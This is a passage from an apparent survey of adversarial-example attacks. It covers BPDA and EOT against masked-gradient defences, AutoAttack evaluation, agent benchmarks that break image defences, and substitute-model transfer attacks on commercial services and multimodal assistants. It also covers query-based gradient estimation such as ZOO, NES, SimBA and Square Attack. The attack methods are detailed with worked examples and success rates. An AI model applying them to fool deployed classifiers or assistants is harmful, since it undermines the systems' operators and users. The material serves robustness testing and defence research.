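The remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the model forwards with the real defence in place. During backpropagation, it replaces the step that hides the gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden jump with a gradual ramp.

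Many defences clean up an image before classifying it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG. The cleaned image looks much like the original, so the attacker can treat the cleaning step as if it did nothing on the backward pass. Suppose the toy road-sign classifier rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1. Small changes to a pixel at 0.5 then have no effect, so the true gradient is zero. BPDA skips the rounding on the backward pass and recovers the usual gradient of −0.85 for pixel a and 0.12 for pixel b. After six steps of 0.01, the pixels are at 0.44 and 0.56, which the defence rounds to 0.4 and 0.6, and the margin drops from 1 to 0.6. A total change of slightly more than 0.25 flips the label, the same as without the defence.

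The resulting gradient is approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. The attacker must also keep the real defence on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth stand-in on both the forward and backward passes, the attack was far weaker against one defence and useless against another.

Random defences call for a different remedy, called expectation over transformation or EOT. Suppose the gradient for one pixel comes out as −2.1, 0.9, −1.4 and −0.6 on four runs of the same model. An attacker who relies on a single run may move the pixel the wrong way, but the average, −0.8, gives a better idea of which direction usually works. EOT therefore follows

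(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_k) / k

where each g is the input gradient from a run with fresh random choices. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Athalye had developed the technique with other colleagues for the 3D-printed turtle, which had to fool a classifier from many angles.

One random defence resized each ImageNet photograph by a random amount and placed it at a random position within a border. Its designers had tested it against attacks on a small, fixed set of these combinations of size and position, and called an attack on many more of them "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced the accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs. Another defence switched off neurons at random, and its designers had tried only single-step attacks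 on it. Averaging ten gradients at each step also reduced its accuracy to zero.

The table compares the accuracy that four of the defences had in their designers' tests with the accuracy that remained under the new attacks.

| Defence | Images | Designers' tests | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
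| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary images look like, to clean up each input by moving it towards a more probable image. The clean-up takes a long chain of computation, and PixelDefend's designers had dismissed attacks on the whole system as too difficult. BPDA avoided computing a gradient through this chain by treating the clean-up as if it did nothing. For such defences, Athalye and colleagues also suggested searching only among images that the clean-up would leave unchanged, so that the attacker does not need its gradient.

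The researchers also attacked Defense-GAN, a similar defence for MNIST. They found adversarial examples that a perfect clean-up would have left unchanged, but the real clean-up was imperfect and altered them. BPDA then fooled the defended model on only 45% of images, so they counted the defence as partially broken. They needed no new gradient technique to defeat one other method, a detector of adversarial examples that its designers had not intended as a complete defence. It missed examples that the classifier misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

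The two defences that did not obfuscate their gradients both used forms of adversarial training. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Adding thermometer encoding made it less robust. The encoding's designers had measured 80% accuracy for the combination, but BPDA reduced this to 30%. They had trained the network on examples from an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so the network had never learned to resist a strong attack.

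### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest a defence is masking its gradient:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterated one. The iterated attack has more chances to correct its course, so it has probably become stuck.
- An attack without access to the gradient, such as a score-based or transfer attack, does better than a full-access attack. The full-access attacker has all the same information and more.
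- An attack with an unlimited budget does not fool the model every time. It should, because the attacker could replace the whole image.
- Random guessing within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The designers' own results for thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. Adversarial examples transferred from another network cut the accuracy of their adversarially trained model to 67%, while their full-access attack left it at 80%. The list may not catch every case of masking, and a defence that shows none of these signs can still have adversarial examples that nobody has found.

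Making the attack slower doesn't count as a defence either. Athalye and colleagues argued that if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds for one model and one second for another that is equally robust, the extra nine seconds add no robustness.

### Adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues asked designers to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which use everything the attacker knows about the defence. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack for the new version. Testing with adaptive attacks had become standard practice by 2020, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, all of which the designers had tried to test this way.

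No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that each defence needs an attack carefully tuned to it. Testing a defence is hard partly because designers have to attack their own work. Since one successful method is enough for an attacker, designers have to show that no method can succeed. When an attack fails for a trivial reason, the defence also appears to have worked.

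### AutoAttack

A month later, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released an automatic test called AutoAttack. They described it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It could not replace an attack designed for a particular defence, but it gave every defence the same demanding minimum test. It combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size as it goes.
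- APGD-DLR does the same with a different loss, based on ratios of differences between logits.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the returned scores.

The loss in APGD-DLR is designed for the problem that defensive distillation exposed. Its basic form divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For the stop sign, with logits of 3, 2 and 0, this gives 1/3. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 100/300, which is still 1/3, so inflating a network's logits does not protect it from this attack. Square Attack does not use the gradient, so it may succeed where masking has stopped the other three attacks.

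Croce and Hein gave two reasons for combining four attacks in AutoAttack. Some attacks fail badly on certain classifiers, but in their tests at least one of the four always worked well. Attacks with similar success rates may also fool the same model on different images. If two attacks each fool a model on 50 of 100 images, and only 30 of those images are the same, together they fool it on 70. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands every attack on it.

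AutoAttack became the standard test largely because it is convenient. It has no settings to tune, so researchers cannot weaken it by choosing a poor step size, and it takes about as much computing time as the tests designers were already running. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to compare defences, and covered more than 120 models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). That paper also introduced a way to assemble the combination of attacks automatically. RobustBench lists each model's best known accuracy estimate next to its AutoAttack result, since another attack may find more adversarial examples.

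AutoAttack's success is compatible with what Tramèr and colleagues concluded, because people and algorithms contribute different things to an attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, notes that simple algorithms such as PGD break image defences far more effectively than a person could by hand. But a person may still have to work out which loss to use, or how to get a useful gradient through the defence, before the algorithm can begin.

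### Stronger ensembles in 2026

AutoAttack measures accuracy at one chosen budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue that this can mislead, because one model may be more robust than another against small changes but less robust against large ones. They use attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image, so one set of results gives the accuracy at every budget. For example, if the smallest changes for five images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, the model's robust accuracy is 40% at a budget of 0.03 and 20% at 0.06.

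Scionis and colleagues build their ensembles from a large pool of attacks. At each stage, they either add an attack or give more computing time to one already in the ensemble, choosing whichever brings the greatest improvement for the computing time it adds. They tested the ensembles on 13 defences not used to build them. For L2 changes, an ensemble limited to 4,000 passes through the model did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. For L-infinity changes, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on at most ten.

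AutoAttack's rankings also depended heavily on the budget. When the researchers varied it, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the L-infinity ranking. A small lead on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one defence is better than another. The new ensembles still have AutoAttack's main limitation, which is that they test a model only against the attacks in the pool. A defence that masks its gradient in a way that defeats all of those attacks will look robust until somebody designs an attack for it.

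### Agents that attack defences

Designing such an attack takes expert work, and language models may be able to do some of it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tests this with agents, which are language models that can write code, run it and act on the results. The benchmark has 75 implementations of image defences. Of these, 24 come from a course in which students practise breaking defences, and have clean, simple code. The other 51 are real research code. To find them, the researchers narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 suitable ones with public code, but they could get the code to run for only 46.

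Each agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a set limit. The attack succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images. The researchers had the agents work in four stages: run the defended model, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, and extend this to many steps.

An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercise defences but 13% of the real ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%). Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in the required form and made 22 differentiable. The single-step attack worked on 13 and the full attack on 11.

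Some failures were ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. Other failures involved obfuscated gradients. In one case, the agent wrapped the whole non-differentiable step in code that returned the sum of the pixels as its gradient, which was nonzero but useless. The agent never found the right fix when a gradient existed but didn't help the attack.

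The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported higher scores by July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and the best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. These scores probably understate what agents can do now, because they predate the models of 2026. The project's online log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents devised full-access attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The study did not test whether agents can repair the obfuscated gradients of an image defence.

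## Attacks through a copy of the hidden model, since 2016

An attacker needs a model's code and weights to repair its gradient, but customers of an online service see only the model's outputs, and the provider decides how much detail to include. In OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used a thought experiment to ask whether giving less detail would protect a model. Suppose a classifier's output for a photograph is "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the photograph slightly changes these probabilities, so an attacker can tell which changes make "cat" more likely. If the output is only "airplane", a tiny change almost never alters it, and the attacker learns nothing about which changes would help.

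Goodfellow, Papernot and colleagues argued that hiding the probabilities would not remove the weakness, because the classifier still labels every image as it did before. Hiding them is therefore a form of gradient masking. An attacker can still look for the errors by training a separate model that does have a gradient and trying its adversarial examples on the hidden one. The team concluded that "hiding the gradient didn't get us anywhere". This goes a little too far, because the attack requires queries to the hidden model and doesn't always work.

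### Training a substitute

Researchers call the attacker's own model a substitute. Szegedy and colleagues had already shown that adversarial examples can transfer between networks trained on different images, but their method required thousands of labelled images. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had the hidden model do the labelling:

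1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Choose a design for the substitute. It need not match the hidden model's design.
3. Send the images to the hidden model and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
5. Make a new image from each existing one, add the new images to the set, and return to step 3.

Step 5 uses the substitute's gradient to decide what to ask next:

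new image = x + λ × sign(gradient of the substitute's score for the label of x)

Here λ is a small step, usually 0.1. The new images are shifted in the directions that change the substitute's output fastest, because the hidden model's outputs are most useful for training it there. Papernot and colleagues also tried random noise as queries, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from it.

Suppose the substitute already resembles the two-pixel road-sign classifier, and the hidden model has given the label "stop" to an image with both pixels at 0.5. The substitute's "stop" score rises with pixel a and falls with pixel b, so the attacker next queries an image with a at 0.6 and b at 0.4, which is further from the border with "yield". Papernot and colleagues got better substitutes when they reversed the direction every few rounds. Here, the reversed step puts a at 0.4 and b at 0.6, which is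 closer to the border.

The set doubles each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. The researchers could save queries by letting the set double three times, to 800, and then adding only 400 images in each of the next three rounds, for a total of 2,000.

### Attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues first attacked MetaMind, an online service that trained networks automatically. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and received a classifier whose design they did not know. It was about 95% accurate and returned only labels. They then trained two substitute models to copy it. One started from 150 MNIST test images and reached 81% accuracy, and the other started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad and reached 67%.

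They then applied the fast gradient sign method to each substitute, with a perturbation size of 0.3, and sent the resulting images to MetaMind. MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second.

They repeated the attack on digit classifiers they had trained through Amazon and Google. Amazon's service returned probabilities, but the researchers used only the labels. Some substitutes were neural networks, and others used logistic regression, a linear classifier with a softmax output.

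| Substitute | Queries | Misclassified by Amazon | Misclassified by Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| Neural network, with both refinements | 2,000 | 95.68% | 91.57% |

Logistic regression probably did so well against Amazon because Amazon's model was also a logistic regression. The rates include digits that the services would have misread anyway, about 8% of the test set for both Amazon and Google. Changes made with a budget of 0.3 are easy to see, and recognizing handwritten digits is a simple task. Even so, the attack needed only labels, which supports the argument in the thought experiment.

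An inaccurate substitute can still be useful. In a test on traffic signs, examples made with a substitute that had 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those made with two substitutes that had 71% accuracy.

Substitutes can also expose a masked gradient. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. The fast gradient sign method fooled the classifier on 10% of images with the classifier's own gradient and on 39% with a substitute's. After they raised the training budget to 0.3, the substitute attack succeeded on 1.3% of images, so a copy is not enough to defeat a model that actually resists changes of that size.

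### Why adversarial examples transfer

The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so two models with the same signs would produce the same adversarial example. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs for a substitute and its target on 10,000 digits. Random signs would agree half the time. The two models' signs agreed more often than that near the centre of the image, where the strokes are, and the agreement grew as the substitute trained.

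The substitute only has to match the hidden model roughly, because so many pixels contribute to the score. In the earlier example of a linear score with 150,528 inputs, the best change moved the score by 4.7. If a substitute gives the right sign for only 60% of the inputs, the other 40% push the score the wrong way, which leaves 20% of the full effect, or about 0.94. This is still 78 times the effect of a random change.

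Models trained on similar data often agree because they learn similar input-output functions, perhaps by relying on the same features of the data. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) considered two networks that compute the same function but represent images differently inside. Any altered image must affect both networks' outputs in the same way, but a change made directly to one network's internal numbers usually won't work on the other. They then trained ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Attacks on the images worked about as well, or slightly worse, on new networks as on the ones used to make them, while attacks on the internal layers mostly failed to transfer.

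An attack can also fit the substitute too closely. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a budget of 16/255. With the network ResNet-50 as the substitute, the single-step method fooled ResNet-50 on 49% of images and another network, VGG-16, on 55%. Ten steps fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every image but VGG-16 on only 37%. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) reports a similar pattern and suggests that its substitute matched the hidden model's gradient near the original image but not the model's more distant borders. Carrying part of each step's direction over to the next, a remedy called momentum, raised the ten-step attack's success on VGG-16 to 58%.

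### Dissimilar models and several substitutes

ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are both convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Vision transformers instead divide the image into patches and compare the patches with one another. Examples made on convolutional networks transferred less well to transformers, but using four convolutional substitutes together helped considerably. Wang and colleagues measured these success rates for the momentum attack:

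| Target | ResNet-50 alone | Four substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 14.5% | 32.2% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 52.6% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 65.3% |

For a targeted attack on several substitutes, a 2017 survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), gives this objective to minimise:

−ln(α_1 p_1 + α_2 p_2 + … + α_k p_k) + λ × (size of the change)

Here p_i is the probability that substitute i assigns to the attacker's chosen class, and the weights α_i add up to one. A change to the input raises every term only if it exploits a weakness the substitutes share, rather than a quirk of one. This helps only if the substitutes differ. Gupta and colleagues gained nothing from attacking more of their CIFAR-10 networks at once, probably because all ten had the same design.

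The best untargeted attacks now transfer well even between models with dissimilar designs. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the OPS attack, which adds random transformations while computing the gradient, fooled ViT on 90.6% of images with ResNet-50 as its only substitute. Transfer also depends on how the models were trained. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that ordinary PGD examples transferred well between adversarially trained classifiers, even those with different designs, but poorly between these classifiers and ordinarily trained ones.

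A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a poor choice of substitute rather than a robust target. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) accounts for this by treating every other detector in its collection as a possible substitute and measuring the worst case.

Targeted attacks are harder to transfer than untargeted ones. An untargeted attack only has to move an image into the region of any wrong label, but a targeted attack has to reach the region of one chosen label, which may be in a different place in the hidden model than in the copy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested targeted examples on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. The service gave labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of examples made on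 one network and 76% of those made on several, but only 18% of the examples made on several networks received a label close to the one the attackers wanted.

Ten years later, Wang and colleagues found that a basic targeted attack built using four convolutional networks succeeded on less than 1% of images against each of four transformers. A newer method, which learns how to transform the image during the attack, succeeded on between 42% and 94% using ResNet-50 alone. Against an adversarially trained classifier, every targeted method had a success rate of 0.3% or less except OPS, which reached 45%.

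### Transfer to commercial models in 2026

Recent attacks target multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. Many use CLIP models, which are openly available, as substitutes. CLIP models turn images and captions into lists of numbers that can be compared. The attacker alters one picture until its numbers resemble those of another, and succeeds if the hidden model describes the second picture when shown the altered one.

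Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, made their images using three CLIP models, without querying the targets. With a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against ten commercial models, with rates of 77.2% against GPT-5.4 and 81.6% against Claude 4.6. On six of the ten, average success fell from 81.4% at this budget to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. Another language model judged whether the descriptions matched, so the exact rates depend on its judgement and on the threshold for a match.

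*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on newer models with a budget of 16/255. Attacks built with four CLIP models as substitutes succeeded on 60% of images against GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding two substitutes of other kinds raised these rates to 73%, 75% and 99%. The main tests used only 100 pairs of images, and with a budget of 4/255 the attack remained weak against both GPT models.

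The first few substitutes may bring most of the benefit. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 13% or 16% of the time with one substitute, 41% with two and 45% with four.

Making a model give one particular answer can still be difficult. In *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), researchers altered exercises to try to make AI assistants choose a designated answer. Their best settings worked only 8.7% of the time on average across five GPT models. They used the older momentum attack, so newer methods might do better.

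### Learning from labels or from probabilities

Papernot and colleagues used only labels because real attackers can see labels more often than probabilities, though they acknowledged that labels reveal less about the model. The two-pixel classifier shows how much less. The margin between "stop" and "yield" is a weighted sum of the pixels plus an offset, so an attacker has three numbers to find. If the service returns probabilities with enough digits, each answer gives the margin at one point:

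| Pixel a | Pixel b | Label | Margin from the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Stop | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Stop | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Stop | 0.9 |

Raising a by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the margin, so the weight of a is 3. Raising b by 0.1 subtracts 0.1, so the weight of b is −1. The offset must then be zero. The same answers give the margin between "stop" and "speed limit", so three queries are enough to copy the classifier's probabilities exactly. An attacker who saw only the labels would get "stop" all three times and learn almost nothing about the weights.

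Solving for every weight takes many queries, even in a small neural network. Papernot and colleagues note that Florian Tramèr and colleagues needed 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 weights and offsets of one such network. Papernot's group used 2,000 queries to train substitutes with more than 100,000 weights and offsets, because a substitute only has to resemble the hidden model.

Substitutes can also learn more from probabilities during ordinary training. With labels, the attacker uses a standard classification loss, which pushes the substitute towards complete certainty that the image is a stop sign. With probabilities, as *MISLEADER* (2025) describes, the attacker can minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

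p_1 ln(p_1/q_1) + p_2 ln(p_2/q_2) + … + p_K ln(p_K/q_K)

Here p is the hidden model's probability for each class and q is the substitute's. The sum is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so minimizing it also trains the substitute to give "yield", the second most likely class, a probability of 0.259. Researchers later copied a commercial spam filter using the scores it returned.

Some information never appears in labels, however many queries the attacker sends. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) points out that the overall scale of the logits is one example. An attacker does not need the scale to make adversarial examples, because it does not affect the borders between classes.

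The accuracy of the substitute also depends on which queries the attacker chooses. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) started with no images and needed about 2 million queries to train a CIFAR-10 substitute to 75% accuracy. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) used an image generator and the hidden model's output probabilities to reach 88.8% with 5,000 queries, while the hidden model scored 93.9%. Five older methods given the same probabilities and number of queries scored between 10.7% and 13.4%, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

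## Recovering the gradient from returned probabilities, since 2017

An attacker who can see a model's probabilities can estimate its input gradient without training a copy of it. The attacker changes the image slightly, queries the hidden model again and measures how far the score moved. Enough of these measurements give an estimate that can replace the true gradient in attacks such as PGD. In 2017, researchers showed that such attacks could succeed almost as often as attacks with full access to the model. Most work since then has focused on reducing the number of queries.

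### Measuring one pixel at a time

Let f(x) be the score the attacker wants to change, such as the loss or the margin. Write e_i for a change that raises input i by 1 and leaves the others alone. For a small step h,

f(x + h e_i) ≈ f(x) + h g_i + ½ h² c_i

f(x − h e_i) ≈ f(x) − h g_i + ½ h² c_i

Here g_i is the entry of the gradient for input i, and c_i is the curvature, the rate at which g_i itself changes. Subtracting the second line from the first removes both f(x) and the curvature and leaves 2h g_i. Dividing by 2h gives the central difference:

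g_i ≈ [f(x + h e_i) − f(x − h e_i)] / 2h

The remaining error shrinks with the square of h. An attacker could save nearly half the queries by comparing f(x + h e_i) with f(x) instead, but the error from curvature would no longer cancel.

For the two-pixel stop sign, the score is the loss and h is 0.01. The returned probabilities give a loss of 0.3406 when pixel a is 0.51 and 0.3576 when it is 0.49. The difference is −0.0170, and dividing by 0.02 gives −0.85. This is the same rate that backpropagation gave using the model's weights.

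Each input takes two queries, so a full gradient for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, takes 301,056 queries. PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reported that Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, one gradient would have cost more than $700.

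### Cutting the cost with coarse grids and groups

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used central differences to run the Carlini-Wagner attack without seeing the logits. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its gradient. They replaced the logits with the logarithms of the returned probabilities, and found the logarithm essential, for the same reason that Carlini and Wagner had preferred logits to probabilities.

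They avoided computing the full gradient by measuring 128 randomly chosen inputs at a time, updating those inputs, and then choosing another 128. Each round takes 256 queries, and the image starts to improve after the first round.

For ImageNet photographs, Chen and colleagues had to reduce the work further, because the network under attack took images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 inputs. They searched for a 32 by 32 grid of changes, also with three colours, and stretched it to cover the whole image, which reduced the number of unknowns to 3,072. For a difficult image, they later switched to grids of 64 by 64 and 128 by 128, and used more queries on regions where the changes had already been large.

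On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO's untargeted attacks always succeeded, and its targeted attacks succeeded 98.9% and 96.8% of the time, with changes about as small as those of the full-access attack. Targeted attacks through a substitute model succeeded at most 26.7% of the time on MNIST and 11.5% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, ZOO fooled the network on 88.9% of 150 images, using up to 384,000 queries for each, but the changes were about three times as large as with full access. The researchers also made the network label a bagel a "grand piano", to which it had originally given a probability of 0.0006%. This attack took about 3.9 million queries, and a version that searched the finest grid from the start failed.

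In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues used fewer queries by changing several pixels together. When an image moves along a direction v, the score changes at the rate g·v, where g is the gradient. If v is 1 for every pixel in a group and 0 elsewhere, this rate is the sum of the group's gradient entries. They used the average of those entries as the estimate for every pixel in the group. With random groups of eight, estimating the gradient for one CIFAR-10 image took 768 queries instead of 6,144.

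A group's average gradient can be wrong for individual pixels. In the road-sign classifier, the margin between "stop" and "yield" is 3a − b, so its gradient is 3 for pixel a and −1 for pixel b. If the attacker measures the two as a group, both get the average of 1. The attacker therefore darkens both pixels, and with a budget of 0.1 per pixel, the margin falls by 0.2. Darkening a and brightening b would have lowered it by 0.4.

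Taking several steps made up for most of this loss. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a single step fooled a network on 86.0% of images using the full set of differences and on 66.8% using groups. After ten steps, the rates were 100% and 99.0%. Each step uses new random groups, so a pixel that moves the wrong way in one step can move back in the next.

Bhagoji and colleagues also used principal component analysis to find the patterns in which typical images vary most, then tried measuring the score along those patterns. This gave better single steps than random groups did, but the attacker needs a collection of images similar to the training data.

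Attacks that use an estimated gradient succeed about as often as attacks with full access to the model. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that they had trained on adversarial examples from an iterated attack. They fooled it on 11.0% of images using the true gradient and on 11.6% using a gradient estimated by central differences.

### Measuring along random directions

The attacker can also change every pixel at once, by a different random amount. Let u be a list of random numbers, one per input, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A central difference along u measures g·u, the overall slope in that direction. Multiplying this one number by u gives a rough estimate of the whole gradient. Its entry for input i is

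(g·u) u_i = g_i u_i² + (the sum of g_j u_j u_i over all other inputs j)

Over many random draws, u_i² averages 1 and each product u_j u_i averages 0. The average of the whole expression is therefore g_i, the entry the attacker wants. With n random directions, the estimate is

(1/n) × the sum over k of u_k × [f(x + σu_k) − f(x − σu_k)] / 2σ

where σ sets the size of the random changes.

In the earlier stop sign example, the margin has a gradient of (3, −1). If the first random direction is (0.5, 1.2), the slope along it is 0.3. Multiplying the direction by this slope gives an estimate of (0.15, 0.36), which has the wrong sign for pixel b. A second direction, (−1.4, 0.3), has a slope of −4.5 and gives an estimate of (6.3, −1.35). The average of the two estimates is about (3.2, −0.5), which has the correct sign for both pixels.

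Ilyas and colleagues arrived at this formula through natural evolution strategies (NES), an optimisation method for improving the average score of a set of noisy copies of the image. When the noise is Gaussian, the formula estimates the gradient of that average. Unlike measuring each pixel separately, it lets the attacker choose n, and even two queries give a usable, though very rough, estimate for every pixel.

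They used 50 noisy copies for each gradient estimate and took PGD steps using the estimate's sign. They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a randomly chosen target class for each and a perturbation budget of 0.05. It succeeded on 99.2% of them with a median of 11,650 queries, enough for 233 estimates. Computing a single full gradient for this network would have taken 536,406 queries.

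### Why a poor estimate is enough

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient shows how good the estimate is. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so n of them capture roughly the part of the gradient that lies in an n-dimensional slice of the space. If the space has d dimensions, each direction holds on average 1/d of the gradient's squared length, and n directions hold n/d. The cosine is therefore about

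√(n/d)

For 100 directions and 150,528 inputs, this is 0.026, an angle of 88.5 degrees.

That is almost a right angle, but the estimate still points slightly in the right direction. A small step along it changes the score by about 2.6% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. But the estimate took only 200 queries, compared with 301,056 for the true gradient, so the attacker makes about 39 times as much progress per query by using the estimate.

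Each step moves partly along the gradient and partly in a random direction perpendicular to it. Over many steps, the random parts mostly cancel, while the parts along the gradient add up. If the gradient stayed the same for 100 steps, which take 20,000 queries, the total change would have a cosine similarity of about 0.25 with it.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget uses only the signs of the gradient's components. In the earlier example of a linear score with 150,528 inputs, a substitute model that gave the right sign for 60% of them moved the score by 0.94. An attacker who measures the slope along 10,000 random directions can move it slightly further. This takes 20,000 queries, about a fifteenth of the number needed for the full gradient, and is enough to flip the label if the score is a margin of 0.9.

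Estimating the full gradient takes more queries for a large image because it has more inputs to measure. This requirement protects large images less than it might seem to, because the small effects of those additional inputs can add up.

### Reusing earlier measurements

The formula √(n/d) suggests two ways to improve the estimate without more queries. The attacker can reuse the results of earlier measurements, which has much the same effect as increasing n, or search a smaller space, which reduces d. Bandit attacks do both, and are named after a problem in which a gambler learns about a row of slot machines only by playing them.

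An image barely changes from one PGD step to the next, so its gradient usually doesn't change much either. NES nevertheless discards its estimate after every step. A bandit attacker keeps a running guess v and uses each new pair of queries to correct it:

1. Draw a random direction u.
2. Measure the score after a small move along v + ηu, and again after a small move along v − ηu, where η sets how far to explore.
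3. If the first move did more to change the score in the attacker's favour, shift v towards u. Otherwise, shift it away.
4. Take a step on the image in the direction of v, and start the next round with the same v.

Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can divide the image into tiles and use one value for each tile. With tiles of 4 by 4 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 has 9,408 unknowns instead of 150,528. If the gradient were constant within each tile, 100 random directions would give a cosine of about 0.10 instead of 0.026. Real gradients are only partly smooth, so the improvement is smaller. ZOO's coarse grids also rely on this smoothness.

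A substitute model can provide an even better starting guess. If the substitute's gradient has a cosine of only 0.2 with the hidden model's gradient, an attacker would need about 6,000 random directions to do as well, by the same formula. If the substitute is a poor match, the attacker can tell from the query results and fall back on random directions.

### Random search

Some attackers don't estimate the gradient at all. They try a random change, query the model and keep the change if the score falls. They need to know only whether the score fell, not by how much.

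SimBA, short for simple black-box attack, tries a list of directions in random order, each either a single pixel or a smooth wave pattern across the image. The attacker adds a small fixed step along a direction and keeps it if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise, the attacker tries subtracting the step, and moves on if that fails too. Where the probability changes nearly linearly, one of the two almost always works, so each successful step takes about 1.5 queries. Because the directions are at right angles to one another, the L2 size of the total change grows with the square root of the number of successful steps. For example, 400 steps of length 0.2 produce a total change of 4.

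Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues designed Square Attack, which tries larger changes at each step. It keeps nearly every input value at one end of its allowed range, where the best change to a linear score would put it. At each step, the attacker resets the changes inside a randomly placed square patch and keeps the new patch if the margin falls. The patches start large and shrink as the attack goes on. Changing a whole patch moves the score much more than changing one pixel, and image classifiers respond strongly to local patterns.

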